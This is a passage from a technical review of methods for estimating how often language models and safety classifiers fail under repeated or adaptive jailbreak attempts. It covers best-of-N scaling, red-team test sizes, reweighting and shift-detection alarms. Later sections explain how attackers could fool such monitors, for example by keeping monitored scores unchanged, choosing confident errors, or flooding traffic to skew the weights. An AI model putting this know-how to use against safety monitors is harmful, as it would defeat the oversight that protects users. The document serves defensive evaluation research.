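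The failure rate per message is still 0.1% in this example. An evaluator could estimate R(Q) perfectly and still mislead readers about how hard it is for a persistent attacker to succeed. The rate per message changes only when the attacker uses earlier results to choose later messages. If the model always fails on one prompt in 1,000, finding that prompt takes 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who then sends it another 1,000 times has caused 1,001 failures in 2,000 messages, a rate of about 50%.

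### When some requests are harder than others

The formula needs more care when attempts have different chances of success. Here, a request is what an attacker wants, and an attempt is one wording of that request together with one reply. Suppose 1% of requests produce a failure on 10% of attempts, and the other 99% never do, however many attempts are made. The average failure rate is again 0.1%, but someone who makes 1,000 attempts at one randomly chosen request has only a 1% chance of success.

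Putting the average into the formula gives 63%, which overstates the risk for this person. The error always goes in this direction because 1 − (1 − p)^N rises more slowly as p grows. The 63% would be correct for someone who picked a new request at random for every attempt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives separate formulas for these two kinds of attacker, so an evaluator has to decide which one they are worried about.

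For attackers who stick to one request, the correct procedure is to apply the formula to each request and then average the results.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) averages each problem's chance of at least one success in this way and checks its predictions against 10,000 samples per problem.

Nobody knows each request's true failure rate. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts per request might use the observed rates instead, but this understates the risk, because a request with no observed failures gets a rate of zero and appears safe however many times it is tried. If its true rate is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance of seeing no failures in 100 attempts and a 99% chance of seeing at least one in 1,000.

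Feng and colleagues instead assume that the rates of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its density at a rate θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). A small α puts many requests close to zero. Averaging (1 − θ)^N over this distribution gives the share of requests that survive N attempts:

E[(1 − θ)^N] = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] N^(−α),

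where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers, and the approximation holds for large N.

With α = 0.1 and β = 99.9, the average failure rate is again 0.1%. The formula gives a 21% chance of at least one failure within 1,000 attempts and 37% within 10,000. If every request had the average failure rate, the chances would be 63% and nearly 100%. Feedback lets an attacker identify requests that produced a failure on the first attempt. Under the same distribution, these have an average failure rate of (α + 1)/(α + β + 1), or 1.1%, which is eleven times the original average.

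For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, N. The average of this chance over all requests falls more slowly, as a power of N, because the easy requests succeed early and hard ones make up a growing proportion of those remaining. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds this pattern both in mathematical problems and in jailbreaking, which means getting around a model's safety training.

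### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To test the Beta method, Feng and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They ran three existing automated attack methods against two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had two automated judges score the replies, giving 12 combinations. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would produce a failure within 1,000 attempts.

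The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that used each request's observed rate. (The paper's introduction gives the error as 1.25, but the 12 individual errors average 1.66.) For one attack method against the Llama model, as scored by one of the judges, the fitted values were α = 0.54 and β = 16.16, so the average rate per attempt was 3.2%.

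| Method | Share of requests with a failure within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Average rate applied to every request | nearly 100% |
| Observed rate of each request | 65.4% |
| Beta method | 88.9% |
| Measured | 88.0% |

Success rates on a single attempt don't reliably show which attack method will do better over many attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to a request's spelling succeeded less often than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but overtook it by the fifteenth. By 1,000 attempts, the spelling changes had reached a 93% success rate and the trained model 75%, according to one judge. The trained model's successes were concentrated on fewer requests.

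The method can also work with fairly few labels. With 80 requests and ten attempts at each, or 800 labels in total, the average error was about three percentage points. People could label that many attempts, although the study used automated judges throughout.

The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, and the remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates, which is worse for safety. The distribution also implies that every request eventually produces a failure. Feng and colleagues offer a version in which some requests never do, but 100 attempts can't distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of one in 100,000, so predictions far beyond the data depend heavily on the assumed shape. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that shape, arguing that the exponent changes with N. Biroli's analysis excludes attacks that build on earlier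 replies.

That exclusion applies to Feng and colleagues' method too. They assume that the attack method stays fixed, that attempts at the same request are independent, and that future requests resemble the ones tested. Under these assumptions the attacker learns nothing between attempts, so the 900th attempt at a request is no more likely to succeed than the first. An attacker who learns from the replies will succeed more often over time, and the first 100 attempts don't show how quickly the success rate will rise. The 1.66-point error is good evidence of how well the method extrapolates to more attempts with a known attack method, but little evidence of how well it would predict the results of a new one.

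### When attack success rates measure the same thing

Evaluators usually report results like these as an attack success rate, but the term covers several quantities. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing such rates is meaningful when the underlying quantities are comparable and each reported rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. To define the quantity, an evaluator has to specify what counts as success, what distribution the requests come from, and what the attacker knows and can do.

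Huang and colleagues compared two attack methods on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. The new method scored 89% and the older one 31%. The new method got 392 replies to each request and counted the attack as successful if the best-scoring reply was a model failure. The older method got one reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of being a failure, 392 replies would include at least one failure 98% of the time, so the difference between 89% and 31% could come largely from the number of attempts.

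Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by sampling 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings for the randomness of the model's output. The average failure rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one failure in 49 replies rose with randomness. Many requests became less likely to produce a failure on a given reply, while others went from almost no chance of failure to a small one, which a few dozen attempts turn into a much larger chance of at least one failure. Two systems with the same average failure rate can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to fail under repeated attempts.

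They also found that asking Llama 2 7B Chat the same unmodified question 50 times produced at least one failure for 83% of 160 requests. In an earlier comparison by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness may have come from repeated attempts.

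The choice of requests also affects the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that Chu and colleagues had classed as prohibited political activity. They considered only one a request whose answer would clearly break the policy, seven borderline and two harmless. Errors by the judge can distort the comparison further.

### How large a test would have to be

Most safety benchmarks are passive, meaning that the prompts are fixed in advance and don't respond to the model's replies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts such a test needs before a result with no failures is good evidence of safety. The calculation compares a model with an unacceptable failure rate p to one with an acceptable rate rp, where r is less than 1. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds that the model is the unacceptable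 one by

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

To bring this factor down to some threshold τ, the test needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)].

The required number of prompts is inversely proportional to the failure rate. With r = 0.5, Kaur obtains these sizes:

| Reduction in the odds | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
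| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A regulator who starts with even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs the hundredfold reduction. If no one can test more than 100,000 prompts, even a twofold reduction is impossible for failure rates below about 0.0014%. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, because the true rates are largely unknown.

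Kaur then applied the arithmetic to eight existing test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. A model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting through seven of the eight without a failure. Meeting the same standard for a 0.1% failure rate takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has. A model with that lower rate would get through the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used suite, without a failure 59% of the time. The suites do worse at comparing two models. If one model fails 1% of the time and the other half as often, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% to 59%. Kaur assumed the failure rates and took only the sizes from the suites, so the audit involved no new tests of models. The smallest and largest suites also measure other things, namely excessive refusal and multiple-choice knowledge.

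Repeated attempts make the requirement stricter. Suppose an evaluator wants 95% confidence that someone with N independent attempts has at most a 5% chance of causing a failure. The failure rate per attempt must then be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/N), or about 0.051/N. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 58N test attempts without a failure, or about 58,000 for an attacker with 1,000 attempts. The bound still holds if failure rates vary between requests, because using the average rate can only overstate the risk. But the test attempts must come from the same distribution as the attacker's.

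Testers can get more evidence from each trial by adapting to the model as an attacker would. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign of adaptive testing breaks an unacceptable model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One unsuccessful campaign then reduces the odds that the model is unacceptable ninefold, as much as about 4,400 passive prompts without a failure at p = 0.1%. However, if the campaign would break an acceptable model 85% of the time, an unsuccessful one reduces the odds only by a factor of 1.5.

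A tester who sends 100 prompts, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one trial, because the prompts are not independent. A second trial requires a different tester who knows nothing of the first attempt. The evaluator also has to know how often the procedure succeeds against a model with a known weakness. Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report this rate.

### Attackers who copy one another

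This may overstate how capable most attackers are. Many probably paste in a prompt they found online and give up if it doesn't work. If so, much of next month's attack traffic will consist of prompts already in this month's logs, and past failures will predict future ones quite well.

Copying prompts restores overlap, because a label on one copy is informative about the others as long as the model hasn't changed. Suppose 90% of attack messages are copies of labelled prompts with a failure rate of 20%, and nothing is known about the other 10%. The overall failure rate of attack traffic must lie between 18% and 28%. If attackers send 1% of all messages, this range adds only 0.1 percentage points of uncertainty to the failure rate across all traffic.

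The relevant success rate is also lower for copiers than for determined attackers. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the success rate of the best single template, used for every request, from the share of requests that at least one template can break. If three templates each work on a different third of requests, the first figure, which applies to someone who copies one popular template, is 33%, and the second is 100%.

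The 90% figure describes past traffic. When a developer blocks a popular prompt, people who relied on it look for another, and a new one can spread quickly. If the share of messages copied from labelled prompts falls to 40%, the range in the example widens to 8–68%. Labelling the new prompt narrows the range again, but only after people have started using the prompt. Past traffic therefore predicts attacks fairly well except just after someone discovers a new prompt, when it predicts them poorly.

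Copying also makes a large log less informative than its size suggests. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of prompts in each family of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If 3,000 labelled attack messages consist of 30 templates with 100 copies each, and ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 59 independent observations. They may be enough to estimate precisely how well those 30 templates work, but they provide much less information about how well a new template would work.

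Outsiders cannot easily tell how much real attack traffic is copied. Kaur knows of no large public collection of it, though developers could check their own logs. Even a high figure would measure the number of copied messages rather than the harm they do. If one attacker in 1,000 writes original prompts and seeks something far more dangerous than the rest, a forecast based on the other 999 can accurately predict the overall failure rate and still miss the most dangerous failures.

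## Reweighting old labels when attackers choose the new inputs

Reweighting works as it does in polling. If young people are 20% of voters but only 10% of respondents, pollsters count each young respondent twice. In a safety evaluation, each labelled example likewise counts in proportion to its importance weight, w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

Nobody can write down p(x) or q(x) for a chat message, but an evaluator can estimate their ratio from two samples of inputs:

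1. Mix some inputs from the labelled sample with an equal number of new ones, and record where each came from.
2. Train a classifier to estimate c(x), the probability that input x came from the new traffic.
3. Convert this probability into odds, c(x)/[1 − c(x)], and use the odds as the weight.
4. Take labelled inputs that played no part in the training, multiply each label by its weight, and average the results.

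This section calls the model in step 2 the traffic classifier, to distinguish it from the system under evaluation. *Lecture 4* (2024), from a University of Pennsylvania course on trustworthy machine learning, uses Bayes' rule to explain why the classifier's odds work as weights. If the training data contains equal numbers of labelled and new inputs, c(x) = q(x)/[p(x) + q(x)], so the odds are q(x)/p(x). If it contains k new inputs for every labelled one, the odds are k times too large and the evaluator divides them by k.

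With correct weights, the average is unbiased:

E_P[w(x) L] = Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] m(x)

= Σ q(x) m(x) = R(Q).

Cancelling p(x) requires overlap, and the last step requires the covariate-shift assumption because m(x) comes from inputs labelled under P. Even with perfect group weights, selection within groups still biases the estimate.

### Mandoline and user-defined slices

Whole inputs differ in many ways that are unrelated to failure, and these differences can make the weights wrong. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Mandoline*, give an example with two features. One affects the system's accuracy. The other has no effect on accuracy, but its values under P and Q never overlap, so every labelled input gets a weight of zero and the estimate is zero. Weighting by the relevant feature alone gives the correct estimate.

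Their method, Mandoline, lets the evaluator choose the relevant features. The evaluator writes slicing functions, which are short rules that check an input for some property, such as whether a comment contains the word "women". Let φ(x) list the results of these rules, along with any pairs of rules that the evaluator considers related. Mandoline then uses weights of the form

w(x) = exp[δ · φ(x)] / E_P[exp(δ · φ(x))],

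and chooses the numbers δ to make the reweighted labelled sample resemble the new inputs. At the best δ, each property is as common in the reweighted sample as in the new one. The evaluator can also specify how often each rule makes mistakes, and the method corrects for them.

Chen and colleagues tested Mandoline on image and text classifiers that are now several generations old. In one test, a model classified photographs of faces, and the share of blurry photographs rose from 1% to 30%. Accuracy was 97.5% on sharp photographs and 91% on blurry ones, so overall accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.6%. With blur as the only slice, Mandoline estimated the new accuracy to within 0.16 percentage points. The table compares average errors, in percentage points, for this test and two others. The second test changed how often comments mentioned various identity groups. The third moved from a single genre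 of text to many, in a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Change in the inputs | Old accuracy, unadjusted | Traffic classifier | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| More blurry photographs | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Different mix of identity groups | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| More genres of text | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

In the first two tests, Chen and colleagues created the shift by resampling on the same properties they gave Mandoline as slices. The mix within each slice therefore hardly changed, which made the tests easier. The change of genre was more realistic because the slices captured only part of it. Mandoline's largest error across eight models was 5.9 points there, compared with 17.9 for the traffic classifier.

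None of the tests involved an attacker, but the one on HANS came fairly close. HANS is a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. In the ordinary labelled data, the second sentence did not follow from the first in only 1.7% of such pairs. In HANS it does not follow in half of them, so a model that treats shared words as evidence that it follows will often be wrong. Chen and colleagues considered this shift so hard to estimate that they first moved 1% of HANS, with its labels, into the labelled sample.

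With only a slice for reused words, Mandoline's error was 16.9 points. Adding slices for negation, word order, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced it to 5.9. Adding the output of a traffic classifier that perfectly identified the HANS pairs in the labelled sample reduced it further to 0.6. The estimate could then draw directly on labelled HANS pairs, but someone who invents a new attack does not give the evaluator a labelled 1% of its inputs.

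Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on Mandoline's error. Writing h for the relevant properties that the slices g leave out, the bound includes the term

Σ Q(g) Σ |q(h given g) − p(h given g)|,

where the inner sum runs over the values of h. This term is zero if the mix within each slice stays the same. For the earlier example, in which attackers send everyday, sensitive and borderline requests and cause failures 60% of the time, it comes to 1.15. A failure rate cannot be wrong by more than 100 percentage points, so a bound of 115 points tells the evaluator nothing.

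### Large weights and the effective sample size

Even correct weights have a cost, because an average that depends heavily on a few labels is imprecise. The effective sample size measures this cost as the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² ≈ n / E_P[w²],

where the approximation holds because correct weights average 1. The formula assumes that outcomes vary equally at every weight. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, call it a popular heuristic.

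In the three-group example, everyday, sensitive and borderline requests make up 90%, 9% and 1% of P, and 50%, 30% and 20% of Q. Their weights are 0.56, 3.33 and 20, so

E_P[w²] = 0.5²/0.9 + 0.3²/0.09 + 0.2²/0.01 = 5.28,

and 10,000 labels are worth about 1,900. The borderline group contributes 4 of the 5.28, though it contains only about 100 of the labels.

For rare failures, the loss can be much worse than this, because the inputs with the largest weights may also fail most often. If 10% of borderline inputs fail, the 100 borderline labels include about ten failures. Each counts 20 times, so together they contribute 2.0 of the 2.35 percentage points in the estimated failure rate. The estimate has a standard error of 0.64 points, which an evaluator could match by labelling only about 560 inputs drawn directly from Q.

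The attackers in that example also select failing prompts within each group. Suppose an evaluator knew the correct weight of every prompt, and P could produce all of those prompts. The weights for failing prompts would range from about 126 to 328, E_P[w²] would be about 149, and the 10,000 labels would have an effective sample size of 67. So even without any bias, strong selection leaves very little usable data.

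Evaluators often clip large weights, replacing any weight above some limit with the limit itself. Clipping makes the estimate more stable, but can keep it below the true value. If no weight exceeds 10, the average of w(x)L is at most ten times the average of L. With a failure rate of 0.28% under P, the expected estimate is at most 2.8%, even when the true rate under Q is 60%.

A formal guarantee can require more data than the effective sample size would indicate, because many bounds depend on the largest weight and not on the average of w². *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case where the weight is about 21 for a small set of inputs and 0.99 for the rest. The effective sample size falls by only about a sixth, but any bound that scales with the largest weight is as loose as it would be with a sample 21 times smaller.

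### Attack inputs that have no labelled counterpart

Where overlap fails, the weighted average leaves out every input that P never produces, however large the other weights are:

E_P[w(x) L] = Σ q(x) m(x), summed only over inputs with p(x) > 0.

Dividing by n in effect counts every new kind of input as safe. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as Chen and colleagues did in their experiments, treats new kinds of input as if they failed at the same rate as familiar ones. Suppose 40% of attack messages are of a kind that P never produces and fail 90% of the time, while the other 60% fail 2.35% of the time. The true failure rate is 37.4%, but dividing by n gives 1.4% and dividing by the sum of the weights gives 2.35%.

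Correct weights average 1 when overlap holds, but in this example they average 0.6, which could serve as a warning. Rescaling the weights removes this warning, though, and when the weights are estimated, a low average can also be hard to distinguish from error in the traffic classifier.

An evaluator could replace overlap with an assumption that similar inputs fail at similar rates. The University of Pennsylvania lecture derives a bound that, in the notation used here, is

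R(Q) ≤ R(P) + K × W(P, Q).

W(P, Q) is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that inputs would have to move to turn P into Q. K is the largest change in failure probability per unit of distance. The bound holds even if P and Q don't overlap, but it is useful only if K is reasonably small. For a language model, rewording a question slightly can change the failure probability from zero to one. K would then have to be so large that the bound would usually exceed 100%.

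### Weighted conformal prediction

Estimated weights are hard to check directly because nobody knows the correct ones. Some of the best evidence on how they behave comes from conformal prediction, a method that gives each input a set of possible labels instead of just one. Its coverage is the share of inputs whose set contains the true label. If the weights are right, coverage stays at its intended level after a shift.

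A safety classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful. Each of n labelled prompts gets a score s_i, equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the score at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. The prediction set for a new prompt contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold, so it may contain "harmful", "harmless", both or neither. If the new prompt comes from the same distribution as the labelled ones, its true label's score is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking, so the set contains the true label with probability at least 90%.

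When the distribution changes, the positions are no longer equally likely. Tibshirani and colleagues correct for this by giving each labelled score the share

w(x_i) / [Σ w(x_j) + w(x)]

of the total, where x is the new prompt. The new prompt's own share, w(x) / [Σ w(x_j) + w(x)], goes to a score of infinity. The threshold is the smallest value at which the shares of the scores up to that point add up to 90%. They prove that this restores coverage if covariate shift and overlap hold and the weights are correct up to a constant factor. According to *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, the method has become the standard tool for such shifts, and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates it with two groups that have different frequencies under P and Q.

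The share at infinity protects against very unfamiliar inputs. If w(x) is so large that the new prompt's own share exceeds 10%, the threshold is infinite and the set contains both labels. The set then always includes the correct one, but it doesn't help in deciding what to do. With 300 labelled prompts whose weights average 1, this happens once w(x) exceeds about 33.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five features each. They created a known shift by resampling the test data, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a target coverage of 90%. Without weights, average coverage fell to 82.2%. The correct weights raised it to 90.8%, and weights estimated by either of two traffic classifiers raised it to 91.0%. This was a favourable case, with few features and a smooth shift that one of the classifiers could represent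 exactly. But in about 2% of cases the other classifier estimated c(x) as exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues had to clip its output.

### How weights collapse in high dimensions

Text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which can make the traffic classifier fail completely. In the single-author preprint *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested weighted conformal prediction on four safety classifiers whose embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. Each test used 300 labelled prompts and 200 prompts from after a shift.

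With more dimensions than examples, a classifier can often separate two samples perfectly, even if they differ only by chance. It then gives every labelled prompt a near-zero probability of being new, so every weight is close to zero. Leong clipped weights to between 0.1 and 10, which set them all to 0.1. Equal weights don't affect an average, so the method no longer adjusted for the shift.

This happened for three of the four classifiers, on all three shifts tested. It is easy to miss because 300 equal weights give an effective sample size of 300, the highest possible, which would reassure an evaluator watching for a low one.

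To test whether the problem requires a real shift, Leong split one set of prompts at random and trained a traffic classifier to tell the halves apart. For Text-Moderation, one of the collapsing safety classifiers, the traffic classifier was 94% accurate on its training data but no better than chance on new data. About 30% of the weights fell to the minimum although there was no shift between the halves. The fourth safety classifier, a version of the language model DeBERTa, did not have this problem. Leong could not run the check on the two largest models.

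Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights raised coverage on a shift to publicly collected jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The weights also became very uneven, and Llama Guard's effective sample size fell from 300 to about 20. At 64 dimensions ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and at 128 both models' weights did. Leong measured the gain in coverage only on this shift.

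These gains are weak evidence that the weights were correct. All the labelled prompts were harmless and all the later ones were harmful, so the change was not covariate shift alone. Leong fixed the new prompt's weight at 1, so the coverage guarantee doesn't apply. Coverage can also rise simply because more sets contain both labels, and Leong did not measure the size of the sets. The experiment does show fairly clearly that reducing the dimensions makes the weights vary again.

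Attacks can be compared with milder changes on DeBERTa, because its importance weights did not collapse completely. When the new prompts were paraphrases of harmful requests, reweighting recovered 39 of the 51.5 points of coverage lost. When they carried suffixes that an automated attack had optimised against DeBERTa, reweighting recovered only 2 of the 32.5 points lost, and 92.7% of the weights were at the minimum. The attack had apparently moved the prompts to a part of the embedding space with almost no labelled examples, so this looks like a failure of overlap as well as of estimation.

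Using fewer dimensions also makes the groups coarser. The 32-dimensional versions kept 82–91% of the variation in the embeddings, but the details that determine whether a prompt causes an error could be in the rest.

### Attackers who influence the weights

Attackers can affect the estimate through the inputs they want to succeed, but they can also send inputs that change the weights. In *Adversarial Poisoning of Importance Weighting in Domain Adaptation*, Umer, Frederickson and Polikar (2018) studied weights from a logistic regression classifier on synthetic data. An attacker with full access to the training data could badly distort the weights by inserting a single point. Attackers with limited access could still distort them significantly.

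That attack targeted the labelled data, which a developer can protect by controlling who collects and labels the examples, but anyone who can send a message can add to the unlabelled data. Umer and colleagues did not test attacks on the unlabelled data, but logistic regression treats its two classes alike, so extra points in either class can move the boundary. Because it fits one boundary to all the data, inputs of one kind can also change the weights of inputs that look quite different.

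Group weights are easier to analyse. Suppose the new traffic has the 50%, 30% and 20% shares from the example, and someone doubles its volume by sending everyday requests. The shares become 75%, 15% and 10%, and the reweighted estimate falls from 2.35% to about 1.2%. The new shares accurately describe all the messages that arrived. But the estimate understates the failure rate among everyone else's messages, and if the evaluator uses it to forecast the following week and the extra requests stop, the forecast will be too low.

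### Whether an alarm on unlabelled inputs helps

If reweighting fails after an unusual shift, an evaluator might still be able to detect the shift and distrust the estimate. A simple test is to measure the traffic classifier's accuracy on inputs held back from training. When P and Q are identical, this should be about 50%, because the classifier has no difference to detect. With 1,000 such inputs, half from each source, it would get 527 or more right by chance less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator can raise an alarm at 527.

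This test controls false alarms well, but it needs many inputs to detect rare attacks. Suppose attackers send 1% of the new messages and the rest follow P. Even a classifier that recognises every attack message would be right only 50.5% of the time, because it would still have to guess about the others. The test would need about 27,000 held-back inputs to have an even chance of raising an alarm.

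Leong tested a different alarm, which compares the safety classifier's latest scores with earlier ones. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = the largest value of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|,

where each F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. The alarm goes off when D exceeds a threshold set from streams without a shift. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections. Combining four classifiers, five shifts, 20 random seeds and two window sizes gave 800 tests.

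The alarm correctly detected the change in 694 of the 800 tests (86.8%). A detection counted as correct only if a matching stream without a shift produced no alarm. With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Every shifted stream eventually caused an alarm, and the other 106 tests failed because of false alarms.

These figures look good partly because the task was clear-cut. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the scores would have changed even if the classifier had stayed perfectly accurate. Leong states that the benchmark measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. In a separate simulation, harmful prompts had to make up at least 20% of the stream before the alarm detected them 80% of the time. A method that adds up small deviations over a longer period could detect a share of 4% after about 930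 prompts.

Ordinary variety in the traffic can also cause false alarms. When Leong replaced the harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on representative traffic brought it down to 2.6%. A developer can do that for known kinds of traffic, but a new, harmless use could still set off the alarm. On the same mixture, the false-alarm rate of the method that adds up small deviations reached 100% in one run and hardly changed in another.

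### Attacks that leave the monitored statistic unchanged

Every alarm of this kind monitors some summary of the input, T(x), such as its group or score. If T(x) has the same distribution under P and Q, independent inputs from Q set off the alarm at the false-alarm rate, just as independent inputs from P do. The failure rate can still differ greatly between P and Q.

In the three-group example, suppose an attacker keeps the ordinary shares of 90%, 9% and 1% but sends only failing prompts from each group. The failure rate rises from 0.28% to 100%. Because the group shares do not change, all the group weights are 1 and the reweighted estimate stays at 0.28%. An alarm based on group shares would not detect the shift either, even with unlimited traffic, because the attacker changes only which prompts are sent within each group.

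Leong observed something similar with 22 attack prompts that DeBERTa had wrongly scored as safe. Their scores were about 0.01, similar to those of harmless prompts, and the alarm missed them in 38 of 40 runs. An alarm that monitored Llama Guard's scores went off in 14 of the 40 runs on the same prompts, because that classifier tended to score them as more dangerous. The runs reused the 22 prompts, so they do not give a reliable detection rate. Text limits had also cut the attack suffix from four prompts, which DeBERTa scored as harmful. The result still makes sense, because the attack worked by changing the score that the alarm monitored.

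Monitoring more features makes an attack harder to hide. Leong tested an alarm based on full embeddings on 120 ordinary shifted streams, and it detected all of them. But the alarm also responds to harmless changes, and an attacker may still find prompts that cause failures but have normal-looking embeddings. The developer has to label some of the new inputs to detect a rise in failures that leaves the monitored features unchanged.

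## Estimates from model confidence and from disagreement between models

Reweighting uses only the inputs. But an evaluator can also run the system on every unlabelled input with little effort, and the outputs might show where the system is likely to be wrong. Confidence and disagreement methods use these outputs.

Researchers developed both kinds of estimate for classifiers, which assign a probability to each label in a fixed list and choose one. One safety example is a filter that labels each message to a chat assistant as harmful or harmless. A failure is a wrong label, so the failure rate is the filter's error rate. These methods fit the assistant itself less well, because its word probabilities measure how likely a wording is, not whether the reply breaks a safety rule.

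### Average confidence and ATC

A filter's confidence in a label is the probability it gives to that label. If the filter is calibrated, labels with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and its average confidence on new prompts equals its accuracy on them. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes this average as one of the most widely used estimators. But neural networks tend to be overconfident, and calibrating them on P usually doesn't keep them calibrated on Q.

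Garg and colleagues proposed Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which uses only the ranking of the scores:

1. Give each labelled input a score s(x), such as the classifier's confidence.
2. Find the threshold t at which the share of labelled inputs scoring below t equals the known error rate.
3. Report the share of unlabelled inputs scoring below t as the error rate on Q.

Suppose the filter mislabels 50 of 1,000 labelled prompts and gives 50 of the 1,000 a confidence below 0.70. The threshold is then 0.70. If 1,200 of 10,000 new prompts score below the threshold, the estimated error rate is 12%.

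The prompts below the threshold don't have to be the mislabelled ones. Perhaps only 30 of the 50 are, and the other 20 errors have higher scores. The numbers still match, because the 20 confident errors balance the 20 correct labels below the threshold. In general,

Err_Q − Pr_Q(s < t) = Pr_Q(wrong and s ≥ t) − Pr_Q(right and s < t).

The choice of t makes the right-hand side zero on P. ATC is accurate on Q if confident errors and unconfident correct answers are equally common on Q too.

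Natural shifts often seem to roughly preserve this balance, perhaps because a change like blur lowers confidence and accuracy together. Garg and colleagues tested ATC on corrupted images, re-collected versions of standard datasets, new subpopulations and several shifts from real applications. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. However, their impossibility result implies that ATC must fail on some shifts.

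### Selected inputs that fail with high confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy as the share of inputs that score above a confidence threshold. Attackers can inflate this estimate by sending prompts that the filter mislabels with high confidence. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and attackers send 1,000 prompts that the filter mislabels, 990 of which score above it. ATC estimates 99% accuracy on these prompts, when the true accuracy is zero.

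If these prompts make up 10% of the traffic and the rest resembles P, the true error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%. The ATC estimate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 1%, or 4.6%. This is lower than the 5% error rate before the attack, so the developer would conclude that the filter had improved slightly.

The radar study says that average confidence and ATC both need the covariate-shift assumption, but that assumption isn't enough. An attacker who keeps resending the 20 confident errors from the labelled sample changes only how often each prompt occurs. Covariate shift and overlap therefore both hold, but ATC estimates an error rate of zero. This happens because ATC in effect distinguishes only between inputs above and below its threshold, and the attacker has selected failures from those above it.

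Attackers can select prompts that cause confident errors without seeing any confidence scores. If the developer sends low-confidence prompts to a human reviewer, the errors that get through are mostly confident ones, and attackers will keep and share the prompts that caused them.

### Confidence scores on attacked inputs

Published tests of ATC on attacked inputs are hard to find, but several studies have measured confidence on such inputs. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) reports results for an image classifier with no special protection against attacks. The classifier correctly labelled about 95% of ordinary images but none of the images altered by a standard set of attacks. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.9%, so an evaluator relying on average confidence would have estimated its accuracy at about 98% instead of zero.

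ATC's performance is harder to predict. The classifier's confidence averaged 100%, to two decimal places, on ordinary images it got right. The threshold could therefore have been above 97.9%, and ATC would then have counted many of the altered images as errors. ATC would probably do worse on another classifier in the study, which was trained on attacked images to resist them. That classifier's confidence averaged 75% on altered images it got wrong and only 57% on ordinary images it got right.

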